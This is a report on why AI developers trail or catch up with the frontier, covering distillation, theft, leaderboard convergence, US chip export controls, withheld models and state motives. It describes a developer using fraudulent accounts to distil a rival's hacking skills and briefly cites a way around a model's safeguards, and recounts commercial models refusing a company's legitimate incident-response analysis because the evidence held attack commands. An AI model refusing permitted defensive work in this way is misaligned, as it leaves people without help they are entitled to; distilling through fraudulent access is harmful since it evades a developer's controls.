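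One case suggests that blocking can work. Z.ai first tried to extract the hacking skills of Anthropic's most advanced model, Fable, but found its defences harder to break and switched to Claude Opus 4.6. The defences therefore forced Z.ai to learn from a model about four months older than the first Fable model. Z.ai still made progress. It released GLM 5.3 in August, and Epoch AI's researchers later got the model to build working attacks on Firefox.

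If blocking had a large effect, followers should lag further behind in computer security, where developers restrict access most, than in general capability. Epoch AI's estimates fit this, but CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2.

In April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, argued that models built on distillation might fall further behind as detection improved, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). There is no sign of this yet. Moonshot's lag was about a month shorter for Kimi K3.1 Pro than for Kimi K3, though it might have been even shorter without defences against distillation.

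### Theft

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the same thing as someone who downloads open weights, except that the stolen model can be at the frontier or even unreleased. Stolen code or designs would help a follower train its own models. Theft could therefore pass on more than any other channel, and within days.

There is little public evidence that espionage has spread AI know-how to followers, though a successful theft might remain secret. In 2024, US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with taking trade secrets about AI and passing them to two companies in China, according to Axios. Cottier left espionage out of his study because it did not seem to have played a part in the spread of models like GPT-3.

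The distillation campaigns are some evidence against large-scale theft of weights. A developer with Claude's weights could run the model on its own chips and collect as many answers as it liked. It would not need thousands of fraudulent accounts, and Anthropic could not detect or block its queries. The companies that Anthropic accused therefore probably did not have the weights of the models they were querying.

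### Are developers converging?

If know-how spreads quickly, developers should improve fastest where they are furthest behind. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) tested this in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, using ratings from LM Arena, where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Their data covers 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026, across eight categories including coding, mathematics and creative writing.

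For each new release, they compared how much a developer improved in a category with how far it had trailed its best rival there:

improvement = developer's usual gain in the category + field's gain that quarter + β × gap + remainder

They estimated β at 0.48. This means that if a developer trails by 30 points in mathematics and 10 in writing, its next model should gain about 10 points more in mathematics than in writing, other things being equal. The relationship was positive for 10 of the 12 developers with enough releases to test. Chance could produce some of this relationship, because a model with an unluckily low rating tends to be followed by one with a higher rating. The researchers checked for this and concluded that noise alone did not explain the result.

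The field also became more crowded. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the first-ranked and tenth-ranked models fell by 53%, and the gap between the first and the fiftieth fell by 66%. One developer can hold several of the top ten places, but the number of developers within 100 points of the leader also rose 2.4-fold. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes, so users often prefer the answer from a developer slightly behind the leader.

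These results fit the technology explanation, but they don't prove that know-how spread. Developers may instead be investing more in their weak areas, as they do in the researchers' mathematical model, and the researchers make no claim about causes. User votes may also understate the remaining differences, because many everyday questions are too easy to separate the best models. For example, Artificial Analysis's move to more private tests widened the measured gap between the leader and the best open-weight model.

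Some differences also persisted. In 29 of 104 developer-category combinations, the developer was relatively strong in every quarter or relatively weak in every quarter. Anthropic, for example, was always weaker in the general English category than its overall rating would suggest. Either some know-how does not spread easily, or developers keep choosing to work on different things.

### Which channels matter at the frontier

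Whether a channel for know-how matters at the frontier depends largely on when a follower can start using it. If the channel opens only after a rival releases a model, a follower can use it to close most of the gap but not to overtake the rival.

| Channel | When it becomes available | Importance at the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Staff moves | when someone leaves, possibly before a release | high |
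| Proof that something works | when the leader announces or sells a model | high for developers that already have the compute |
| Publications | when the leader publishes, if it does | low while leaders publish little |
| Distillation | when the leader offers hosted access | useful for catching up, but not for leading |
| Open weights | when a developer publishes the weights | low, since the best are months behind |
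| Theft | at any time | potentially high, but with little public evidence |

The American leaders can turn a hint into a model quickly because they already have the chips and the people, as DeepMind did in 2020. Staff moves and proof that something works therefore matter most among them, and help explain why the lead changes so often. Chinese developers have fewer chips, so distillation helps them more. It can give them a worked answer that would have taken much more compute to discover, and may explain why they lag less than one would expect from their computing power. For developers further behind, open weights and publications matter most.

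A follower that relies on distillation also remains dependent on the leader. The Shanghai researchers who trained Qwen on o1's answers warned that relying on the technique too much could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs. To reach a new level first, a Chinese developer would need methods it could not learn from American models, and enough compute to discover them.

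## Testing whether governments can delay followers

If computing power largely decides who reaches the frontier, a government that controls the supply of chips should be able to delay everyone else. The United States has tried to delay China this way since October 2022. In 2026 it also restricted access to some finished models.

### How chip controls are meant to work

American companies design the best AI chips, so the US government can require a licence before anyone sells them abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. BIS describes the aim as restricting China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make them. Blocking chip purchases reduces China's supply now, and blocking sales of chipmaking machines slows its production of replacements.

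The formula used earlier for the Chinese lag implies that a developer that loses half its computing power falls about three months further behind, and one that loses nine-tenths falls ten and a half months further behind. Even a strict ban should therefore delay a developer by only months, unless the developer's share of the leader's computing power keeps shrinking.

### Weaker chips and stockpiles

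The October 2022 rules covered a chip only if it was powerful and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded by making the H800, a version with slower connections, for Chinese customers. DeepSeek used H800s for its V3 and R1 models, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026).

In October 2023, BIS replaced its test of connection speed with a test of performance density, or computing power per unit of chip area. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains that BIS also extended its licensing requirements to 43 countries because China had been buying chips through intermediaries. The new rules stopped sales of the H800 to China, but the H800s already there kept working. Fifteen months after the rules changed, DeepSeek released R1.

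A sales ban therefore works slowly, and buyers can prepare for it. In 2024, Chinese companies imported $30.9 billion of chipmaking equipment, which Gradient Flow's *Why AI Efficiency Outruns Hardware Shortages* interprets as stockpiling ahead of new restrictions. That December, BIS tightened the rules on that equipment and on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

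### The withdrawn diffusion rule

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration tried to control the world market for advanced chips through its AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required a licence to send these chips to any country except eighteen allies and partners. It capped exports to many other countries, and licence applications for the most sensitive destinations were likely to be refused. It would also have been the first rule to control the weights of the most advanced closed models, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025).

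The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply. Chipmakers had argued that it would push customers towards Chinese technology, and the European Commission complained that it gave dozens of countries second-tier status, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*.

### The H200 decision

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is at least two generations behind Nvidia's best chips, but about six times as powerful as the H20, the best chip Nvidia could previously sell to China, according to Goel's *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments*. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began reviewing applications case by case in January 2026. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200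 shipments to China* (2026), shipments to China could not exceed half of those to American customers, and the chips had to pass through the United States for testing and a 25% tariff.

In July, a senior Commerce Department official told Congress that very few H200s had reached China so far, according to Quaggin (2026), *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. The Chinese government was now also limiting imports by approving each one separately, because it wanted companies to buy Chinese chips. By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s. They and Alibaba had won approval in January to buy more than 400,000 in total, according to Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

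In November, Nvidia stopped shipping the chips without explaining why. About 600,000 H200s were then in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, Financial Express reports. By BIS's measure, an H200 is as powerful as an H100, so the combined power of these chips equals a fifth to a third of China's total computing power. Beijing was therefore holding up about as much computing power as smugglers are thought to have brought in. Companies may use the chips in Hong Kong, but Goel notes that data centre space and electricity are limited there.

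### Smuggled and rented chips

Smugglers usually send chips through a third country. The best-known suspected case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company with data centres in Malaysia. It bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years and denies diverting any to China, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and that the Justice Department now leads a criminal inquiry.

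Renting was easier and appeared to be legal. A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could pay to use one in a foreign data centre. The analyst Dylan Patel said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* in January 2025 that ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud providers, and that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data centre capacity in a few years, much of it for Chinese companies.

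BIS previously advised that export rules did not cover providing computing power as a service, since the provider ships nothing to the customer. In May 2026, it confirmed only that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies need a licence to buy advanced chips, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026).

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts renting itself. It covers any data centre outside the United States that provides companies based in China, or in certain other countries, with more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is twice its peak rate of multiply-and-add operations, in trillions per second, times the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit is

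12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

or 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s, by the calculations in National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The largest American training clusters have more than 100,000 chips, so a data centre below the limit is far too small to train a frontier model. Chinese developers can still use small clusters for experiments or to serve customers.

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, though American companies that report their shipments are exempt. Data centres that already served Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Because the text covers only foreign data centres, a Chinese company can apparently still rent chips in the United States.

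BIS now says its 2023 rules have always banned such rentals. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that this contradicts the earlier advice, and that BIS had asked Congress for new powers to control remote access. A company that challenges the rule in court may therefore have a reasonable case.

### Home-made chips

The last way around the controls is to make chips in China. Huawei designs the leading Chinese AI chips, called Ascend, but can't get enough of them made. According to a leaked transcript that DeepSeek hasn't confirmed is authentic, the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that he wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model but received 16,000. He reportedly expected the shortage to last about three years.

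Restrictions on machinery help explain the shortage. SMIC, China's main maker of advanced chips, pays 40 to 50% more than Taiwan's TSMC to produce comparable chips, and only about a third as many of them work, according to estimates in Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working*. Chinese chips are also less powerful, with Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT performing two quadrillion low-precision operations per second and Nvidia's Rubin 35 to 50 quadrillion, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports.

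### Reported delays

The clearest evidence that a lack of Nvidia chips delays AI developers comes from DeepSeek. In 2025, Chinese officials encouraged it to train its next model on Huawei chips. The attempt failed and delayed the release, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025), and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training. The developer and the project stayed the same while the chips changed, so it is reasonable to attribute the delay to them. But DeepSeek still had Nvidia chips, so official encouragement caused at least part of the delay. DeepSeek has since resumed its move to Huawei and is rewriting its software for Huawei's Ascend chips.

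Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but missed the date. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, attributes the delay so far partly to better defences against distillation. The rental rule took effect only on 19 November, so it can't explain why the model was already late. One source said the rule could push the release into 2027.

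Moonshot is more exposed because it prefers to rent chips abroad. It releases a major model about every six months and expects the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its foreign computing power. One person familiar with the company thought Kimi K4 might slip to around the middle of 2027. Moonshot is now looking for chips to rent in Europe.

If Moonshot released a new model every 12 months instead of every six, its best available model would be eight months behind the leader on average instead of five, even if each new model were still only two months behind at release. Smaller updates such as Kimi K3.1 Pro would reduce the difference.

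These are forecasts from anonymous sources, and Moonshot might have reasons to exaggerate the harm. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, expects the gap to widen in the near term. He told VOA (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026) that blocking distillation mainly affects the post-training behind smaller updates, while the loss of rented chips affects the pre-training of major new models. If he is right, the smaller updates should be delayed first.

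### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

Comparing the Chinese lag before and after each rule seems a natural test, but it gives strange results:

| Change | Lag before | Lag after | Problem with the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| First controls, October 2022 | three years or more, by some experts' estimates | seven months on average, 2023 to 2025 | The first figure is a guess, and ChatGPT soon showed followers what was possible |
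| Ban on the H800, October 2023 | no comparable figure | 130 days (DeepSeek-R1, January 2025) | DeepSeek trained R1 on H800s |
| H200 sales allowed, January 2026 | 130 days (DeepSeek-R1) | 95 days (Kimi K3, July 2026) | Almost no H200s had reached China by July |
| Rental rule, November 2026 | 64 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | no major Chinese model yet | Existing data centres have until February 2027 |

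The three-year estimate comes from *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026). Taken at face value, the table would imply that both banning chips and allowing them shortened the lag.

While the rules changed, methods spread, Chinese developers spent more and distillation grew. Short lags can also lead to stricter rules, since American officials have more reason to tighten them when Chinese developers catch up. Strict rules would then coincide with short lags even if every rule worked.

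The right comparison is with the lag that Chinese developers would have had at the same date without the controls. Nobody can observe that lag, so researchers have to estimate it. One technique, synthetic control, builds a substitute from cases that the policy did not affect. As *Causal Inference Using Factor Models* (2026) sets out, the estimate is a weighted average:

outcome without the policy = w₁ × case 1 + w₂ × case 2 + …

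Researchers choose the weights so that the average matches the affected case before the policy began. The effect is the difference after that point between the actual outcome and this average.

This would be hard to do for China as a whole. There were few large language models to compare before October 2022, and no other country has a similar group of developers not subject to chip controls. American developers are a poor comparison because the controls may have helped them by leaving more chips for American customers.

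A fair comparison would also have to match developers on funding. Chan told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese start-ups lack computing power because of both export controls and limited capital. A Chinese start-up that could not afford 100,000 Nvidia chips would not have had them even without the controls.

The rental rule offers a better test, because it affects some Chinese developers more than others. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on foreign data centres than other Chinese developers do. Researchers could compare the two groups before and after the February deadline:

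effect = change in lag of exposed developers − change in lag of other developers

If Moonshot's lag grew by five months and DeepSeek's by two, for example, the rule would have added about three months. Subtracting removes anything that affected both companies equally, such as a sudden advance by the American leaders. It would understate the rule's effect if Moonshot bid for chips inside China and left fewer for DeepSeek. Better defences against distillation came at about the same time and could also distort the result if they hurt one company more than the other.

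Until then, the existing lag gives a rough upper limit on how much the controls have delayed China. Chinese developers are about five months behind American ones in general capability. The controls can account for more than five months only if Chinese developers would otherwise be ahead, which is possible but unlikely given how much more money the American leaders spend. The controls have therefore probably delayed China by months rather than years.

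### Did the controls help China?

Some critics think the controls made Chinese developers stronger. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) presents DeepSeek-R1 as a dilemma for supporters of the controls. If the ban worked, DeepSeek showed that it didn't need American chips, and if DeepSeek obtained the chips anyway, the ban failed. But DeepSeek used H800s, American chips made to comply with the rules, so R1 shows what a developer could do with slightly weaker chips rather than without any American chips.

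A related argument is that scarcity forced Chinese developers to become efficient. An opinion article in the Hindustan Times, *China’s Z.ai and America’s Self-Defeating AI Strategy*, cites Z.ai, which the United States blacklisted in January 2025. About six months later, Z.ai released GLM-4.5, a competitive model that ran on only eight H20 chips. However, running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so we can infer little from that number about how many chips Z.ai needed to train GLM-4.5. Efficient methods also stop helping followers catch up once the leaders adopt them. DeepSeek publishes its methods, and an American developer can apply them with many more chips.

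The controls may also have influenced what Chinese companies sell. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that the controls encouraged China to concentrate on cheap open-weight models close to the frontier and on getting businesses to use them. This could win China a large share of the world market without bringing it closer to reaching the frontier first.

The most serious objection to export controls is that they help Chinese chipmakers. Every chip Nvidia can't sell in China is a potential sale for Huawei, and those sales pay for better factories. Asia Society replies that Beijing wanted its own chip industry before the controls, and that the controls only forced companies to use worse chips at a critical time. Beijing's limits on the H200 support this reply, since they show that it will protect Chinese chipmakers even when American chips are available.

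The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* treats Huawei's low output as evidence that export controls work. It calculates that three million H200s would have given China more computing power in 2026 than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029. China's estimated total computing power today is also less than three million H100-equivalents.

Both sides could be right over different periods. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* compares the controls with the Cold War controls of the United States and its allies, which delayed rivals in getting technology but did not stop them. Chan likewise expects a shift to domestic chips to widen the gap at first but make China less vulnerable later. Triolo calls 2027 a critical year for finding out whether Huawei's systems can handle long training runs. If a Chinese developer trains a model close to the frontier entirely on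 Chinese chips, the controls will have lost most of their power to delay the next such model.

### Withholding the models themselves

In April 2026, Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software, citing a leap in hacking ability. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) says Anthropic reported that the model had autonomously found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* found that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was less clear.

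On 9 June, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including those living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Rhodium Group links the order to the discovery of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July, after 19 days.

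An executive order in the same month called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing in early November to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell how long it has delayed any model.

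Holding a model back before release could make the Chinese lag look shorter, because the look-back method measures the lag from the leader's public release. If the government delays an American release by 30 days and a Chinese developer does not depend on that release, the measured lag falls by 30 days without any Chinese progress. That is almost half of Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag. A developer that distils American models would also start later, so its measured lag would change less.

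### Who was delayed

Withholding a model gives a security advantage only if it delays attackers more than the people defending against them. Commey builds a mathematical model of this choice for a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights. Attackers and defenders without access look for a substitute, such as another developer's model or stolen weights. The chance that group i has found one by time t, in years, is

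1 − e^(−λᵢt)

where λᵢ is the rate at which the group finds substitutes and 1/λᵢ is its average wait. Commey's example uses a rate of 0.95 for sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies, and 0.70 for defenders. Attackers then wait about 13 months on average and defenders 17. After a year, 61% of attackers would have a substitute, against 50% of defenders. With these rates, withholding the weights delays the defenders more.

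But this isn't enough to justify publishing a model's weights. Opportunistic criminals have few ways to find a substitute, so they gain the most from a public release. Attackers may also find the model more useful than defenders do, and nobody can recall the weights once they are public.

Anthropic's early access for selected defenders resembles one of the policies that Commey compares, in which they get the model first and the public gets the weights later. The head start helps only if the defenders fix their systems before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. The probability of this is

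μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where μ is the rate at which defenders put protection in place, λ is the attackers' rate and τ is the length of the head start in years. With Commey's example values of 2.5 for μ and 0.95 for λ, the results are:

| Head start | Chance that defenders finish in time |
|---|---|
| 2 months | 32% |
| 6 months | 60% |
| 1 year | 70% |
| No public release | 72% |

A longer head start soon adds little, because attackers may find a substitute in the meantime. Commey chose the model's values as illustrations, and nobody has measured the real rates for Mythos. When Commey varied 13 of the model's assumptions across 2,048 combinations, publishing the weights with safeguards was best in 44% of them, giving defenders a head start was best in 31%, and keeping control was best in 18%. These shares depend heavily on which values Commey allowed.

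Judging by the timing of later models, Mythos Preview probably gave defenders a head start of several months, but only at the organisations Anthropic chose. In August, Rhodium Group still expected China to need months to match it. By autumn, Z.ai's GLM 5.3 could build working attacks on Firefox, though not on Chrome in Epoch AI's tests.

The June order did much less to delay rivals. Anthropic did not sell Claude in China, and 19 days is too short to make much difference to a developer that is months behind. A Chinese developer collecting Claude's answers through fraudulent accounts could also turn to older models, as Z.ai had done. Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy. Americans also lost access. The order mostly delayed allies and customers, though the harm was limited because other developers'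 models remained available.

The chip rules can also affect people they don't target. After the rental rule took effect, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, which would delay local companies along with any Chinese tenants.

Safeguards can stop defenders from using a model for security work even when it is on sale. In July, the AI company Hugging Face was investigating an attack on its systems and asked commercial frontier models to analyse the evidence. The models refused because the material contained real attack commands. Hugging Face's staff instead finished the work on their own computers with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, as Commey recounts.

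Rhodium Group reports that the shutdown of Fable 5 provoked a backlash among companies and middle powers. Such experiences make open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, more attractive to customers abroad, partly because nobody can revoke access to weights that a customer has already downloaded.

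## Testing the political and military explanation: which states want their own frontier models

A fair test of the political and military explanation has to establish what each government wanted and how much it was willing to spend, separately from what its developers achieved. Otherwise, as in the nuclear research, it is easy to find a motive for any state that has already succeeded.

### From nuclear motives to AI motives

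Four of the motives that researchers coded for nuclear weapons carry over to AI with small changes:

- Threat: a hostile state has frontier models or is close to having them.
- Alliance: a friendly state's developers sell frontier models, and the government expects to keep its access. This should make a national model less attractive.
- Prestige: national leaders treat a leading model as a mark of rank.
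- Domestic politics: companies, officials or regions stand to gain from a national programme.

The strength of the threat depends on what a government believes about AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", in which AI takes over AI research, so progress speeds up and even a small lead becomes impossible to close. The leader then uses its models to develop weapons that neutralise every opponent's defences. A government that believed this should spend almost any amount to come first. In the paper's "replacement doctrine", AI does much of the work people do now but doesn't overturn the balance of power. A government that believed this would do better to spread AI through its economy.

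Speeches show which motives a government admits to, but making them requires no sacrifice. What a government gives up for frontier AI, such as money, chips or another policy, is stronger evidence.

### The United States and the Manhattan Project that did not happen

American leaders openly express the threat and prestige motives. President Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). At a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, he called the United States "the world leader in superintelligence", using his administration's preferred term for AI (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026).

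The most ambitious proposal for a state programme came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to study relations with China. In November 2024, the commission urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. It defined AGI as systems that match or exceed human abilities in every cognitive domain. MeriTalk reported that the proposal was the first of the commission's 32 recommendations.

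The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* reports that the commission wanted long-term contracts and funding for the leading AI companies. This was a looser arrangement than the original Manhattan Project, which was a government programme from start to finish. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that the United States had to be the first mover, but that the commission had left the details to the executive branch.

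Two years later, Congress had not created the programme. The nearest equivalent is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. A senior Energy Department official called it "on par with" the Manhattan Project, according to MeriTalk's *DOE to Unveil First Genesis Mission Awards July 22* (2026). But it is meant to apply AI to problems such as fusion energy, new materials and medicine, not to train a frontier model.

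Genesis is also small compared with the industry's spending on AI. In July 2026, more than 15 federal agencies committed over $5 billion to it, and the Energy Department selected 278 projects, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together announced $650 billion of AI spending for the same year, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. The federal commitment is less than 1% of that, and about half of what Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter.

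The commission's plan would have had the government fund AI companies. In Genesis, Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others are instead contributing $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the government, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (Wilkinson, 2026). *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Yuqing Liu, 2026) reports that Darío Gil, who leads the mission, has pointed to a gap in the government's own AI supercomputing capacity. The White House has meanwhile asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation, which has funded AI research for decades, from $8.8 billion to $4 billion. That request is hard to reconcile with a belief in the dominance doctrine.

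The government is also a customer, regulator and promoter of American developers. Its business is useful to them but not essential. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Each contract's maximum is a little over 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. The government can also delay a release, as it did in June. In October, Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under the Director of National Intelligence and gave it 120 days to recommend a federal role. The task force has no regulatory powers of its own, according to VOA's *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation*. The government also opposes international rules that might slow American companies down.

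Domestic politics explains part of this promotion. The news magazine The Wire China points out that when AI companies ask for more energy infrastructure, fewer state laws and access to copyrighted data, they warn that America will lose to China. Sagan similarly describes scientists and officers who promoted the bomb because it served their own interests.

The order of events also counts against the political explanation. OpenAI used private investors' money to develop GPT-3, which it published four and a half years before the commission made its recommendation. The government became interested in a national programme after American companies had reached the frontier.

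### China's plans for general AI

Researchers disagree about whether the Chinese state is driving towards AGI or mainly wants industry to use AI widely. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues that AGI has been a goal since 2017 and an increasingly explicit one. Its evidence includes:

- the national AI plan of July 2017, which lists "general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory" among its research topics
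- two study sessions of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, in which Xi Jinping called for scientific breakthroughs in AI (October 2018) and for China to win the advantage in the field (April 2025)
- the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020 with the backing of the city and two national ministries
- programmes for general AI in Beijing, Anhui and Shanghai between 2023 and 2025
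- the national "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035

Much of this depends on the translation of 通用人工智能. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* argues that the phrase can mean either AGI in the American sense or general-purpose AI that works in many fields. The local programmes fit the second meaning at least as well. Anhui, for example, held a "General Artificial Intelligence Innovation Application Competition" and offered subsidies to winners who moved their projects to the province. Its officials may have been more interested in attracting new companies than in building superhuman machines. The Beijing institute is better evidence for the first meaning, because its task is to build agents with the core cognitive abilities of humans.

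China's Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 includes a goal to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document, but takes the word "explore" as a sign of caution. The goal takes up less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued" for a country whose developers had made seven of the world's 28 best language models.

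In the same plan, Beijing uses urgent language about technological self-reliance but not about general AI. A full section on self-reliance calls for "extraordinary measures" to reduce dependence on foreign technology and "decisive breakthroughs" in chips, machine tools and basic software.

China's AI Plus initiative aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to Minval Politika's *Гонка ИИ выходит из-под контроля*, which summarises a Foreign Policy article, although it is unclear what these percentages measure. VOA reports that party and government guidelines from October 2026 set two goals for AI, wider use in industry and a system to keep the technology under control. The guidelines also discourage duplicative investment, which would be surprising in an all-out race.

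Jamestown replies that wide use and frontier research support each other, so evidence for one isn't evidence against the other. This is reasonable, since a government can want both. The plans alone can't settle the question, and how Beijing allocates scarce resources is more useful evidence.

### Where Beijing's money goes

China has a national AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan, or about $9 billion. In October 2026, Wei Wei, who heads the industry ministry's science and technology department, said the fund had invested in a number of good projects, but did not say which ones or how much it had invested. A state venture fund of 1 trillion yuan also covers robotics and other emerging technologies, according to *Evaluating China's AI ambitions under the 15th Five Year Plan* (Gruzer, 2026).

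Some of this money replaces foreign capital. Wang reports in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* that foreign investors took part in 54.8% of Chinese venture deals by value in 2018 and about 20% in 2023. Worsening relations with the United States drove many of these investors away, and American restrictions on investment in Chinese AI sped up their departure. Wang compares the state's approach with its support for solar panels and electric cars, where it financed many companies at once and accepted that most would fail. About 80,000 Chinese AI companies have closed in the past two years. Spreading money across many companies is a common way to build an industry, but it is the opposite of a Manhattan Project, which concentrates resources on a single goal.

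DeepSeek had private funding before it had state funding. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, paid for it through his hedge fund, High-Flyer, and refused outside investment for years, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b*. He changed his mind in 2026, when he needed more money for computing power. The first outside round, in June, raised more than 50 billion yuan, including about 20 billion from Liang himself. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026) reports that the state AI fund received voting rights, but most investors did not. A second round in October raised nearly $16 billion, partly from powerful state institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*.

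The state became a shareholder about 17 months after DeepSeek came close to the frontier with R1. State money can't explain R1, although it may help explain DeepSeek's future models. Liang told investors that he put AGI research ahead of short-term profit, but that was a private founder's goal before the state had any vote in the company.

DeepSeek isn't typical of every Chinese developer. Z.ai grew out of Tsinghua University, a state institution, and has taken money from city governments. Alibaba and Tencent are large private companies with their own revenue, and Moonshot is a private start-up. But the Beijing institute had an explicit mandate for general AI, ministry backing and a three-year head start on DeepSeek, and it is still not among China's leading developers. This may be partly because it bet on different methods, but the government's wish for general AI was not enough to make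 up for that.

### Limits on researchers' travel

Since early 2026, leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have needed government approval to travel abroad. In September, officials began telling some founders and executives that their spouses and children needed approval too, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports that new rules from 15 September also allow exit bans on people who endanger China's "industrial or technological security". Beijing had long applied similar limits to nuclear scientists and the heads of state-owned companies.

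Chinese officials became more worried about losing technology after Meta bought Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders, for $2 billion. The government later ordered Meta to undo the purchase. The travel rules are good evidence that Beijing now regards private AI researchers as a strategic asset. They are weaker evidence that it is pursuing AGI, since a government that only wanted to protect a valuable industry might impose the same rules.

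The rules could even slow Chinese developers down. Staff who travel abroad learn what works from researchers at other companies, and a follower usually has more to learn this way than the leader does. Ambitious engineers may also now leave China earlier in their careers, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Business Times.

### What Beijing has given up, and for what

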